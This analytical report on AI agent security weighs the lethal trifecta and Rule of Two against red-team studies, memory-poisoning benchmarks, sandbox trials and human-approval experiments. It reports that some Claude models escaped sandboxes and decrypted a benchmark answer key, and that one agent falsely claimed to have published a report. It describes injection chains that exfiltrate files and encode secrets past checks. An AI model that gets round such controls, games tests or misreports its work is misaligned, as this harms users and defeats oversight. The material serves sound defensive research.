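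| What the server supplies | Servers |
|---|---|
| Outside text only | 121 |
| Private data only | 149 |
| A way to send data out only | 89 |
| Two of the three | 7 |
| All three | 2 |

The rows add up to 368, two short of Zhao and colleagues' total, which doesn't affect the argument. A reviewer who checked each server for the trifecta would reject two and approve the rest. But a user who picked one server from each of the first three rows would have an agent with the complete trifecta, and there are about 1.6 million such combinations (121 × 149 × 89). Nobody would want most of them, but a reviewer who looks at servers one at a time can't tell which combinations people have installed.

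Suppose that a user installs three servers, and the mail server can send messages but not read them:

| | Untrusted content | Private data | External communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web page reader | Yes | No | No |
| Local file reader | No | Yes | No |
| Mail sender | No | No | Yes |
| Agent using all three | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each server meets only one of the rule's conditions and passes, but an agent that uses all three servers meets every condition and fails. If the user asks for a summary of a hostile web page, the agent can read the page through one server, open a private file through another and email the file out through the third. None of the servers has a fault that its developer could fix.

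Zhao and colleagues tested ten such chains in the coding tool Cursor, which they set to run without asking for approval. Nine leaked data at least once in ten attempts. The chain in the example, built from popular servers for web pages, files and Gmail, leaked data in eight of its ten attempts. The chain that never leaked data combined a web scraper, a work planner and a tool for naming music collections. The researchers think these tools were too unrelated for a model to use together.

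The table also understates the risk of the web reader, because a tool that can open any web address can send data out as well as bring it in. The web reader and the file reader are therefore enough to leak data by themselves. Croce and South (2025), in *Trivial Trojans*, built a similar case from two servers, a malicious weather service and a legitimate connection to a bank. The weather server's instructions got Claude to look up the account balance and pass it back, supposedly to tailor the forecast to the user's budget. Claude's desktop program asked for confirmation at each step, and the researchers assumed that a user would agree.

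The results varied widely by model. When Zhao and colleagues tried the web, file and Gmail chain with seven models or model settings, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each resisted all 75 attempts, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek R1 leaked data in most of theirs. However, the researchers used three fixed wordings rather than adaptive attacks.

Here too the rule was right, but its users would have applied it wrongly. Both rules apply to everything an agent can do, while marketplaces and approval forms tend to assess each component separately, because a component has a name and an owner. Meta's proposal for tools to declare their properties would help, since software could then add them up whenever a user installs something new. But the total can change even if the user installs nothing, because, as Anthropic points out, whoever runs a remote MCP server can alter its behaviour at any time after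 the user has approved it.

### Hostile text that outlasts the session

Meta's rule counts properties within a session, but many agents now start each session by loading saved material, such as notes about the user, instruction files or the state of a scheduled job. If hostile text gets into any of these, the agent reloads it every session. Anthropic lists this among the threats it expects to grow.

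*MemHarmBench* (2026) splits an attack on an agent's memory into two sessions. In the first, the agent reads text meant to be saved in its memory as a standing rule. In the second, the text is gone and the agent gets a legitimate task. The paper records separately whether the agent saved the rule and whether it later followed it. The distinction matters because a developer would fix the two problems in different places.

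An ordinary test can miss an attack that takes effect in a later session. *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (2026) takes cases in which hostile text reached the agent's memory but the attack failed, and retries them in a new session. A test of the original session alone would have counted these cases as successful defences. *Bad Memory* (2026) found a similar problem in two agent systems running four models. Models that refused a malicious instruction sometimes left it in memory, where a weaker model might obey it later. Some agents deleted the hostile text or wrote themselves a new security rule, but others moved the text to a more trusted file.

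*Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (Niu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of attacks on OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant that runs continuously on the user's computer, and two of its relatives. NemoClaw separates some of the agent's processes, and SeClaw adds many more defences. Sixty of the paper's 406 attacks targeted the agent's memory or saved settings. The table gives the percentage of those 60 that succeeded.

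| Model | OpenClaw | NemoClaw | SeClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 78.3 | 80.0 | 41.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 76.7 | 71.7 | 30.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 60.0 | 56.7 | 61.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53.3 | 40.0 | 61.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.0 | 18.3 | 31.7 |

SeClaw more than halved the attack success rate for GPT-5.4 but raised it for Claude Opus 4.6 from 6 in 60 to 19 in 60. On average, its rate was about ten points lower than OpenClaw's. Its memory defence reduced successful attacks on memory by only about one point, so nearly all of the improvement must have come from attacks on the settings. SeClaw prevents most of those by having fewer settings to change.

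Private data can also outlast a session. Eykholt and colleagues tested a second product, a platform for building agents, and found that files from one run remained in later runs, where another user might have read them. A developer who assumed that each run started empty would have underestimated the agent's access to private data (property B).

Meta's wording is partly to blame for this failure, because an agent can comply in every session while its notes carry a stranger's text from one session to the next. Meta could reply that a note is an untrusted input if a stranger's text may have influenced it, so a later session that uses the note and has private files and outgoing mail has all three properties. That reading closes the gap, but it also means that an assistant that reads strangers' mail and keeps notes has property A until somebody erases or checks the notes. The trifecta has no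 session limit, so it doesn't need this fix.

Anthropic suggests running good classifiers when a session starts. That may be the most practical defense for assistants that are useful because they remember things, though classifiers will miss some hostile notes.

### Damage that neither rule counts

Eykholt and colleagues tested a software repair assistant that worked from bug reports, which anyone who could see the code could file. When a report contradicted the code, the assistant often followed the report. An outsider could therefore report an invented error and get the assistant to recommend a harmful change. The trifecta doesn't cover this attack because nothing is stolen. Whether the Rule of Two covers it depends on whether recommending a change to a developer counts as changing state.

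An agent can do harm even if it has no power to act. In 100 of their attacks, Niu and colleagues hid instructions in a document to distort what the agent did with it, for example by making it report that an application should be accepted when the document's own criteria called for rejection. The success rate of these attacks ranged from 17% to 73% across the 15 combinations of platform and model. An agent that reads both outside and confidential documents and can only display its advice is an [AB] design, but an attack of this kind can still do harm if a manager acts on the distorted advice.

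Other failures involve no attacker or hostile text. Anthropic disclosed in its May 2026 post that Claude models had "helpfully" escaped a sandbox to complete a task. One model searched a project's history for the answers to a coding test, and another worked out which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answer key. The models got round restrictions because they were trying to complete their assignments. OpenAI's hypothetical invoice agent shows a milder form of the same fault when it tries to renew a contract without being asked.

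Anthropic's explanation is that more capable models make fewer obvious mistakes but are better at finding unexpected routes to a goal, including ways around restrictions "nobody thought to write down". If so, a developer can't assume that a more capable model makes a loose boundary safer.

These cases fall outside the rules' stated scope, so the rules were neither wrong nor misapplied. Meta lists agent mistakes among the threats its Rule of Two does not cover. Willison treats accidental damage, such as an agent wiping a live database, as a separate problem from prompt injection and worries about it less. The danger is that someone will assume an agent that passes the Rule of Two is safe in general. Meta's internal coding agent passes as [BC], but its design is close to the worst combination for accidents, since few people are watching and a mistake could take down a live service.

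Structural limits still help with accidents. Anthropic keeps users' credentials outside Cowork's virtual machine, so neither an attacker nor an overeager model can take them from inside it. By comparison, Claude Code's automatic mode uses a model to check actions and misses about 17% of overeager ones.

### The cost of a strict sandbox

A developer can avoid all the mistakes above and find that the agent no longer does its job. In November 2026, Singh and Srinivasa measured this in *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) by giving an agent running the open model Gemma 4 a series of small software tasks, in projects that contained a fake secret. Some tasks required the agent to upload a report to an approved service. In the attack tasks, a project file or a tool's output contained instructions to do something harmful, such as sending out the secret or changing a protected file.

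The researchers compared five configurations:

- B0 had no controls.
- B1 had a guard, which inspected each action the model proposed. It checked where a request was going but not what the request contained.
- B2 had a sandbox, which cut off the network and made protected files read-only.
- B3 had both, plus a mediator outside the sandbox that sent any request the guard had approved.
- B4 was the same as B3, except that the mediator refused any message containing a complete line from a file of secrets.

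A pilot ran seven attack tasks and four ordinary ones twice under each configuration, for a total of 110 runs. A larger set of 18 attack tasks and 12 ordinary ones added 300 runs. Singh and Srinivasa counted a run as harmful if the secret reached either of two test servers, if the agent contacted the unapproved server, or if it added or altered a protected file. They checked what the servers had received and which files had changed, because a control's log may record a block even though the data got out another way.

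| Configuration | Harmful attack runs (pilot) | Ordinary runs completed (pilot) | Harmful attack runs (larger set) | Ordinary runs completed (larger set) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B0: no controls | 7 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 12 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| B1: guard | 2 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 6 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| B2: sandbox | 0 of 14 | 6 of 8 | 0 of 36 | 12 of 24 |
| B3: both, with mediator | 2 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
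| B4: both, with line check | 0 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 2 of 36 | 24 of 24 |

The sandbox alone stopped all observed harm in both sets, but it also stopped every upload. In the larger set, all 12 ordinary runs that needed the network failed, and the 12 that didn't need it succeeded. The 50% failure rate therefore reflects how many ordinary runs involved an upload. At a company, anywhere from none to all of the agents' tasks could fail, depending on how many require uploads.

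The mediator restored the uploads but also let the secret out again, because the hostile text had told the agent to add the secret to a message for the approved service. Singh and Srinivasa conclude that "destination authorization is not payload authorization". Anthropic learned the same thing from Cowork, but the experiment compares results with and without the mediator. The line check stopped the leaks in the pilot. In the larger set, it failed both times on one task because the agent sent the secret value without the rest of its line.

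A user would have had trouble noticing the harm, because in the pilot the agent completed the user's task in all 70 attack runs, including the 11 that did harm. In the larger set, it completed 29 of 36 tasks under attack with no controls, and between 23 and 26 with them. Part of that drop may be the controls working properly, since a few tasks counted as complete only if the agent changed a protected file.

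Singh and Srinivasa then looked for a better compromise in several smaller studies. One configuration, which refused all outgoing requests once the agent had opened a sensitive file, prevented the leaks but also blocked legitimate reports. The line check failed again when the agent encoded the secret, and the researchers' measuring program missed three encoded leaks, which they found only when they decoded the messages afterwards. They also ran 80 trials with two existing products, a guard called SafeAgents and a sandbox called OpenShell. Twelve trials had no valid result because the model judging them failed. In the other 68, the sandbox again stopped the leaks but also half of the ordinary runs, and the mediator again restored the uploads but also allowed a leak.

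The researchers' most promising idea was to approve a message's content as well as its destination. They gave the mediator a short list of exact permitted messages. This blocked both attacks, but it also blocked both legitimate reports because the agent had written a line break in a different form. In all four runs, the agent claimed that it had published the report. When the researchers made the rule tolerate formatting differences, both legitimate reports went through and both attacks still failed. But they had designed that version after seeing what went wrong, and they tested it in only four runs. It also allowed only one fixed report, whereas nobody can list every acceptable sentence of an email in advance.

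These are small studies of one model, with attacks that did not adapt to the defences. If an attack succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of no successes in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. So 14 runs without harm are compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true success rate of up to 19%, and 36 runs with a rate of up to 8%. The runs weren't fully independent, since each task appeared twice. The study is stronger evidence that a mediator can undo a sandbox than that any of the configurations is safe.

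Developers of real products also trade security against usability. Anthropic first ran all of Cowork inside its virtual machine, then moved the part that directs the agent outside because any failure at start-up made the product unusable. Anthropic considers this a minor loss of security, since the agent's code still runs inside. It also moved out the MCP servers installed on the user's computer, partly because some needed to work with other programs there. SeClaw blocks every malicious plug-in bundled with an add-on, but only because it doesn't load any bundled plug-ins, so its users lose the legitimate ones too. Even Willison, who worries about the risks, has said he gets enormous value from coding agents with as few restrictions as possible.

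The sandbox in the experiment gave the protection expected from the trifecta rule, so the rule was correct and properly applied. Its defenders can fairly say that an agent that has read both a stranger's text and a secret should not be sending messages freely, and that the lost uploads are a necessary consequence. They can add that nothing is lost when the work needs no network, so a developer has little excuse for leaving the connection open. The rule is much less help to a developer whose agent must read strangers' text, have access to secrets and send messages. That developer is left with Meta's exception for supervised agents.

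## Human approval as a security rule

The Rule of Two's exception for supervised agents relies mainly on a person approving what the agent does. Much other advice also relies on human approval, usually phrased as "keep a human in the loop". For this to work, the person must notice a dangerous request and refuse it. In an experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026, only about one person in seven did so.

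### Why other rules fall back on approval

An approval prompt lets an agent keep all its capabilities, whereas structural limits usually remove some, as Singh and Srinivasa's sandbox did when it stopped every upload. Email-Bot can still read, search and send, and the developer only has to add a button. Approval also covers cases that nobody could list in advance. For example, whether a particular file should go to a particular client depends on what the user wants, and the user is the best person to ask. If something goes wrong, the organisation can also identify someone who approved the action.

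These are good reasons to add an approval prompt, but they don't show that people answer it well. Meta concedes that a design can satisfy the Rule of Two and still fail because a user blindly confirms a warning. It also expects approval to be "disruptive or ineffective" for some agents that run in the background.

### One dangerous command per session

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask its user before running most commands. In auto mode, a classifier decides instead. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment comparing the two. Through a research vendor, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers (developers, according to its chart caption) for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour.

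Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed. The testers refused 143 times (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the whole table:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
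|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a person had also checked everything that auto mode allowed, they would have caught only six of the 116 commands that its classifier missed. If testers had been as good at spotting these commands as the rest, they would have refused about 16. The commands that the classifier missed were apparently harder for people to spot too.

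### What the experiment can show about ordinary work

With this many testers, chance is unlikely to have moved the 13.6% by more than about two percentage points. The testers were not looking for a trap, which is the right condition for studying how people respond to routine prompts.

The test still differed from real work. The testers had no project of their own to lose and may have assumed that a research vendor wouldn't let them do real damage, so they had less reason to read the prompt than someone who might wipe their own laptop. But people often take more care when they know they are being evaluated, and Anthropic chose clearly dangerous commands. Testers might have approved subtler ones more often. These differences could have raised or lowered the refusal rate, so 13.6% is not a good estimate of how often developers refuse dangerous commands at work. The comparison with auto mode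 is more reliable, because people would have to refuse more than six times as often to match it.

The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The drop looks like fatigue, but the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the moment of the swap at random.

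Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions in which users approved actions themselves, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode, and those who prefer manual approval may do different and riskier work.

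### The arithmetic of adding reviewers

An obvious remedy is to ask a second person. If each reviewer independently refuses a dangerous request with probability *r*, the chance that it gets past *n* reviewers is

P = (1 − r)ⁿ

At the 13.6% refusal rate in Anthropic's experiment, one reviewer lets through 86% of dangerous requests, and two let through 0.864², or about 75%. It would take 16 reviewers to do as well as auto mode and 32 to let through less than 1%. At the 5% refusal rate from late in a session, two reviewers would let through 90%.

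Even these figures probably overstate how much the second reviewer helps, because that reviewer reads the same text as the first and may know that a colleague has already approved it. If the second reviewer notices only what the first one notices, the share that gets through stays at 86%. For two equally attentive reviewers, the true share is probably between 75% and 86%.

An attacker may also get more than one attempt. If a hijacked agent makes two dangerous requests and the user independently refuses each with probability 0.136, the chance that at least one is approved is 1 − 0.136², or 98%. The chance would be lower if refusing the first request made some users suspicious enough to stop the agent.

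### How often users approve requests

Claude Code's users accepted 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026). By August the figure was 97%. A high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless. If one request in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of them. OpenAI's automated reviewer for its coding agent, Codex, approves around 99% of the requests it reviews, more than people do.

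Many users avoid the approval prompts. As of June 2026, about 48% of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule that let the agent run essentially any command without asking. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks switched off. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions.

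Some prompts also leave out information that users need to answer them well. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt had not told the user enough. For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains, which the prompt does not show.

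For Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, 107 software practitioners described their own habits:

- 47.7% said that they read permission requests carefully.
- 33.6% said that they skimmed them.
- 20.6% said that they approved by default.
- 33.6% said that they had become less careful over time.

One practitioner the researchers interviewed called the reviewing exhausting, and another said that clicking every ten seconds defeated the point of working faster. Reviewers who consider themselves careful may overrate themselves, or they may read every word and still miss the danger. In *From Preventive to Reactive*, a study of code review by Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), only 2 of 14 professional developers caught security problems that the task hadn't mentioned, although they had just been interviewed about security.

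The amount to review is growing as well. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) estimates that even the company's non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce.

### Lessons from browser warnings

People were clicking through security warnings long before AI agents existed. Psychologists call the underlying process habituation, in which people respond less to something the more often they see it. Salerno and colleagues connect approval fatigue with older research on habituation and with studies in which Android users paid little attention to the permissions that apps requested.

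Browser users heed security warnings more often than is commonly believed. In *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt analysed more than 25 million warnings that Chrome and Firefox had shown to real users. People clicked through 70% of Chrome's warnings about security certificates, but fewer than a quarter of either browser's malware and phishing warnings. Certificate warnings often appear on harmless but misconfigured sites, so users may have learned to ignore them. Design probably mattered too, because users clicked through only 33% of Firefox's certificate warnings, which took more clicks to dismiss.

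*Your Attention Please* (2013), by Cristian Bravo-Lillo and colleagues, includes an experiment much like Anthropic's. Participants answered the same dialogue box repeatedly, until a field that had never mattered contained critical information. Some versions of the box delayed the risky choice to direct people to that field, and people who saw those versions were two to three times as likely to make an informed decision. The same improvement would raise Anthropic's 13.6% to at most 41%, still less than half of what auto mode caught.

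### Automated approval as the default

OpenAI released an automated reviewer of agent actions in April 2026. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) explains that frequent approval prompts had made Codex less safe. Some users had turned off every restriction, and a sizable minority inside OpenAI had allowed any command that began with the word "python".

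With Auto-review, Codex runs most commands inside a sandbox, and a separate reviewer agent judges any request to go outside it. In OpenAI's illustration of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stay inside the sandbox. The other 720 go to the reviewer, which approves 713 and denies 7. Codex finds a safer route after four of those denials and asks the user about the other three. Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times.

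On 14 August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. Large companies on its Enterprise plan still had to select the mode at launch, because Anthropic wanted to give their administrators time to review it. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most of its other Claude apps.

Both companies have therefore replaced human approval with a detector, and neither claims that it is infallible. Trębacz and colleagues report that their reviewer denied 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent exceeded its instructions, and that testers had misled it into approving commands. In March, Anthropic reported that its classifier missed 17% of real actions in which Claude had overstepped, but the sample contained only 52 actions, so the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that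 Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a request to "clean up" some work doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the work's history.

Anthropic wrote then that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for anyone who checks every action carefully. It still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to live systems. But the people in its own experiment approved 86% of the dangerous commands, so a company that follows this advice needs reviewers who catch far more of them.

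In a blog entry that shares its title with Anthropic's article, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) points out that auto mode still misses 11%. By Willison's standard, even 99% is a failing grade, so 89% is far from enough against an attacker who can keep trying. Willison also doubts that any version of auto mode could recognise a malicious software package that a project's instructions tell the agent to run. Willison prefers structural limits that keep an agent from reaching data or tools that would let it do harm.

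The change also matters for the Rule of Two, which lets a "reliable" check replace a person but doesn't define "reliable". Auto mode already qualifies if the word means better than human approval, but both auto mode and the testers fall far short if it means good enough to stop a determined attacker.

### Human oversight in law

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) requires companies that build high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, override its output and stop it. Most email assistants and coding agents probably fall outside the high-risk category. The Act originally set August 2026 as the starting date for many of these duties, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay.

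Article 14 is more realistic than the slogan. It names automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, and requires a design that helps overseers stay aware of it. When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must also separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work. The checks must be separate because a second one adds little if the second person defers to the first. But the article sets no minimum for how many mistakes overseers must catch, and an inspector can more easily confirm that a stop button exists than that anyone would press it in time.

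In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 policies. Some prohibit decisions made solely by an algorithm, some require officials to keep their discretion, and others call for "meaningful" human involvement. Green compared these policies with research on how people use algorithmic advice and concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies require. Green argued that the policies also cause harm, because a government can defend a faulty algorithm by pointing to the official who nominally makes the decision.

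Green would require an agency to show that its form of oversight works before relying on it. Green's evidence doesn't transfer directly to coding agents, because the algorithms in these policies mostly advise officials about people, whereas a coding agent asks permission to run a command. But the burden of proof still applies, so a supplier that cites human approval as its main safeguard should be able to say how often its approvers catch a dangerous request.

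### Approvals that are rare, specific and consequential

Defenders of human approval can reply that Anthropic tested a bad version of it. People are unlikely to read the fiftieth technical command of the day as closely as a request to pay an invoice. If an agent asked only about important actions and described them clearly, people might make much better decisions.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) provides the best support for this. In the study, 113 American adults from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the user's request, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. Each prompt described the action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount involved. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of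 the unrequested ones and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones.

That is more than four times the refusal rate in Anthropic's experiment. Some of the difference must come from the set-up, because more than a third of Yan's prompts were for unrequested actions, and participants soon had reason to expect them. Participants also distinguished between actions, as only 21% approved a public post about the user's travels, while 88% approved a phone call to the airport, which many people would consider helpful.

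Yan's results give less support to the idea that fewer prompts are better. In a second group, a model approved eight harmless actions and left the user with ten prompts, including all seven for unrequested actions. These users spent about 12 seconds on each prompt, versus 8 in the first group, yet they blocked slightly less, at 53.9%. A third group wrote its own rules in advance and saw about 11 prompts. Most of these rules were set to "ask", and when the assistant did ask, these users approved 67% of the unrequested actions, compared with 40% in the first group. Perhaps choosing "ask" made them feel they had already taken precautions. Eighteen prompts may also be too few to tire anyone, since the low refusal rate in Anthropic's experiment came after 50 prompts.

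The evidence for prompting people about consequential actions is mixed. People obeyed most browser warnings about malware, and in a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% of practitioners said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them before it starts work, so they do read some of what they are asked to approve. But users can reject a plan as a matter of taste, so the rejection rate is weak evidence that they would spot an attack.

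For the email assistant, a specific approval prompt would show the recipient's full address, the text of the message and the names of any attached files, and would note that the user has never written to this address. If the prompt only requested permission to use the mail tool, the user wouldn't know what they were approving. The software that sends the message has to build the prompt from the message itself, because a hijacked model could describe the message falsely.

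Automated review could make approval requests rare enough for users to give each one their attention. Claude Code returns to manual approval after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, and Codex asks the user to approve a handful of actions in every 10,000. A person's judgement should matter most for these requests, but neither company reports how often users make the right decision.

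### Whether the approver is really accountable

The other defence of human approval is that it keeps somebody answerable for what an agent does. A company can't discipline a classifier, and a customer who loses money wants a person or a firm to put it right. This is a sound reason to give someone authority over an agent, even if that person would miss many attacks, but being answerable for the agent's decisions doesn't mean the person made them.

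In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this with 50 specialists in statistical analysis. Each worked with an AI agent on a policy question that required several judgement calls, each with two defensible options. Unknown to the specialists, a coin flip determined which option the agent favoured. On the analytical decisions, they chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if it had no influence. More than half considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's, and only 15% mentioned the agent when they explained their choices.

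None of these options was wrong, so the specialists did not miss any errors. But they would have been accountable for conclusions that a coin flip had largely determined. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for the position of a person who takes the blame for an automated system they had little control over. An employee who has to approve hundreds of commands a day to keep an agent running is in much the same position.

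## How to test whether a rule works

Anthropic tested human approval by planting dangerous commands and counting how many people refused them. Nobody appears to have published a similar count for the lethal trifecta or the Rule of Two. A company could produce one, but it would first have to restate the rule as a claim that the results could contradict, and security advice is rarely written that way.

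### Advice that no observation can refute

Suppose an adviser tells a company that its agents must avoid the trifecta to be secure. The company ignores the advice and has no trouble for five years. The adviser can say that the attack just hasn't come yet, and if one does come, the adviser was right.

Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, argues that this problem affects every claim that a measure is necessary for security. To refute such a claim, a critic would have to find a system that is secure without the measure. But nobody can observe that a system is secure, because a future attack might succeed. In contrast, one successful attack on a system that uses a measure refutes the claim that the measure is *sufficient*.

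People make both kinds of claim about the trifecta. "An agent that lacks one of the three conditions can't leak data through prompt injection" is a claim of sufficiency, and one such leak would refute it. "A company must avoid the trifecta to be safe" is a claim of necessity, which no amount of trouble-free use can refute. Even the sufficiency claim is testable only if somebody records, before the attack, which conditions the agent meets. Otherwise, a defender of the rule can respond to any leak by saying that the agent met all three conditions after all.

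Herley's main worry is that mistakes go uncorrected. A new attack can justify adding a security measure, but no observation can justify dropping one, so measures pile up until nobody can follow them all. For example, using a different random password for every account protects the other accounts if one leaks. But someone with 100 accounts and 40-bit passwords would have to memorise about 4,525 random bits, including those needed to remember which password belongs to which account. That is like learning the first 1,362 digits of pi.

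Even small security questions are hard to settle. In his talk *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims* (2016), Herley recalls a dispute over whether websites should hide passwords as people type them. In June 2009 the security writer Bruce Schneier agreed with a proposal to stop hiding them. After a week of angry argument, he wrote that he was probably wrong.

Herley considers several replies to the argument. One is to define security as meeting a list of goals, which an auditor can check, but meeting the goals may not reduce break-ins. For example, Herley had used a six-character, lower-case password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident. Another reply is that an attack *can* happen without the measure. That is true of every attack the measure would make impossible, but it gives a company no information about whether to expect one.

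A more promising reply is that a measure only has to make things better. Researchers can test this by comparing people who use the measure with people who don't. If they find no difference, a defender still has excuses. The measure may help only in an emergency, as lifeboats help only when a ship sinks. Attackers may have found an easier route for now. Or the attack may be too rare for the study to detect a difference. If it hits one user in a million each year, researchers would have to follow millions of users for several years.

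The lifeboat excuse is fair, and it applies to agents. The Rule of Two should help only once a model has obeyed hostile text, so comparing agents that nobody attacked would show no benefit even if the rule worked perfectly. Herley's remedy is to state in advance when the measure should make a visible difference. For the Rule of Two, that is when hostile text has reached the model. If restricted and unrestricted agents then do equally serious damage equally often, the rule has failed.

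Herley concludes only that nobody gets feedback on untested measures, not that they are worthless. Wasted effort also matters less when most of it is spent once, at the start, than when people repeat it every day. So approval prompts need better evidence than a restriction that an administrator sets up once, as long as the restriction doesn't block much useful work.

### A randomised trial of phishing training

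Herley and van Oorschot's *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit* found little agreement about what would make security research scientific. One modest answer is to use randomised trials, as medicine does.

Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, tested phishing training, which nearly every large organisation uses. UC San Diego Health, a large healthcare organisation, randomly assigned 19,789 employees to five groups and sent each employee one fake phishing email a month for eight months in 2023. Employees who clicked the link saw some form of training in four of the groups and only an error page in the fifth, the control group.

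Employees in the training groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. Their odds of clicking were 9.5% lower (95% confidence interval: 5% to 14%), so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the wording of the email mattered far more than the training. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked on a message about an Outlook password, while 30.8% clicked on one about vacation policy.

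The study therefore needed a control group. If the organisation had sent everyone the vacation email in the first month and the password email in the last, clicks would have fallen from 31% to 2%, and the training would have looked very effective. Some earlier studies that reported a benefit compared click rates over time without a control group.

Ho and colleagues also found out why the training did so little. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. People who had completed an interactive session had 19% lower odds of clicking later. They may have been more careful people, since they had chosen to finish it, but those who finished the non-interactive version showed no such benefit. The organisation also required a separate security course every year, and employees who had taken it recently clicked about as often as those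 who had taken it many months before.

The trial measured clicks on harmless emails, but a real attacker usually needs more than a click. It is still much better evidence than we have for any rule about agents, because it compares randomly assigned groups and counts what people did.

### What insurance claims can show

Insurers record an outcome closer to the one companies care about, since a claim normally means that a customer lost money. Woods and Seymour (2024), in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?*, reviewed 18 studies that compared organisations' security measures with what later happened to them. One study came from the insurance broker Marsh, which matched customers' questionnaires with their claims:

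| Measure | How many times less likely a claim was |
|---|---|
| Hardening, such as switching off unneeded services | 5.58 |
| Control of powerful accounts | 2.92 |
| Monitoring of laptops and other devices | 2.23 |
| Security training | 1.76 |
| Email filtering | 1.56 |
| Multi-factor authentication | 1.44 |

Multi-factor authentication ranked last among the eleven measures Marsh tested, but in a study of Microsoft accounts it cut the risk of a break-in by 99%. Woods and Seymour suggest that companies may apply it to some accounts and miss others, or that Marsh's customers face more skilled attackers. In either case, a rule that works very well for one account can work much less well for a whole company. Similarly, a rule that works for a single agent could work less well when a company applies it to hundreds.

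These comparisons are weaker than a trial because companies choose their own measures. In another of the studies, 69% of ransomware victims with multi-factor authentication paid the ransom, compared with 81% of those without it. A second proof of identity at login doesn't help anyone recover locked files, so the difference is probably because well-run companies tend to have both multi-factor authentication and good recovery plans. The bias can also make measures look less effective than they are. Financial companies invest in the best measures and still suffer many attacks, because attackers prefer to target those companies.

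Woods and Seymour were both affiliated with Coalition, the cyber insurer whose claims data they used, but their conclusions don't favour any product. The most effective measures were hardening systems and updating software promptly, which an IT team can do with public guidance. They also concluded that how well an organisation implements a measure matters more than whether it has the measure. If so, a form that records only whether an agent has at most two properties will miss most of what determines the outcome.

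Studies of this kind need a lot of data because claims are rare. The insurer At-Bay reported a claims frequency of 0.12% for all organisations, 0.19% for those that ran their own Microsoft email servers and 0.07% for those that used Google's cloud email. A researcher would need about 39,000 companies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect of a measure that halves a rate of 0.12%.

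Little field data exists for agents. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 50 papers on agent security and related engineering. Thirty-three covered attacks, defences or benchmarks, while only three were audits and two dealt with operations. A company that wants to know whether a rule works will probably have to collect much of the evidence itself. The following six steps are one way to do that.

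### 1. State an outcome, a population and an alternative

"Agents should have at most two of the three properties" is advice, so no result could show it to be false. A company with several hundred email assistants could instead test this claim: "When an outsider emails our assistants instructions to leak a private message, those that can't write to new addresses will leak it less than a tenth as often as those that ask the user to approve each email."

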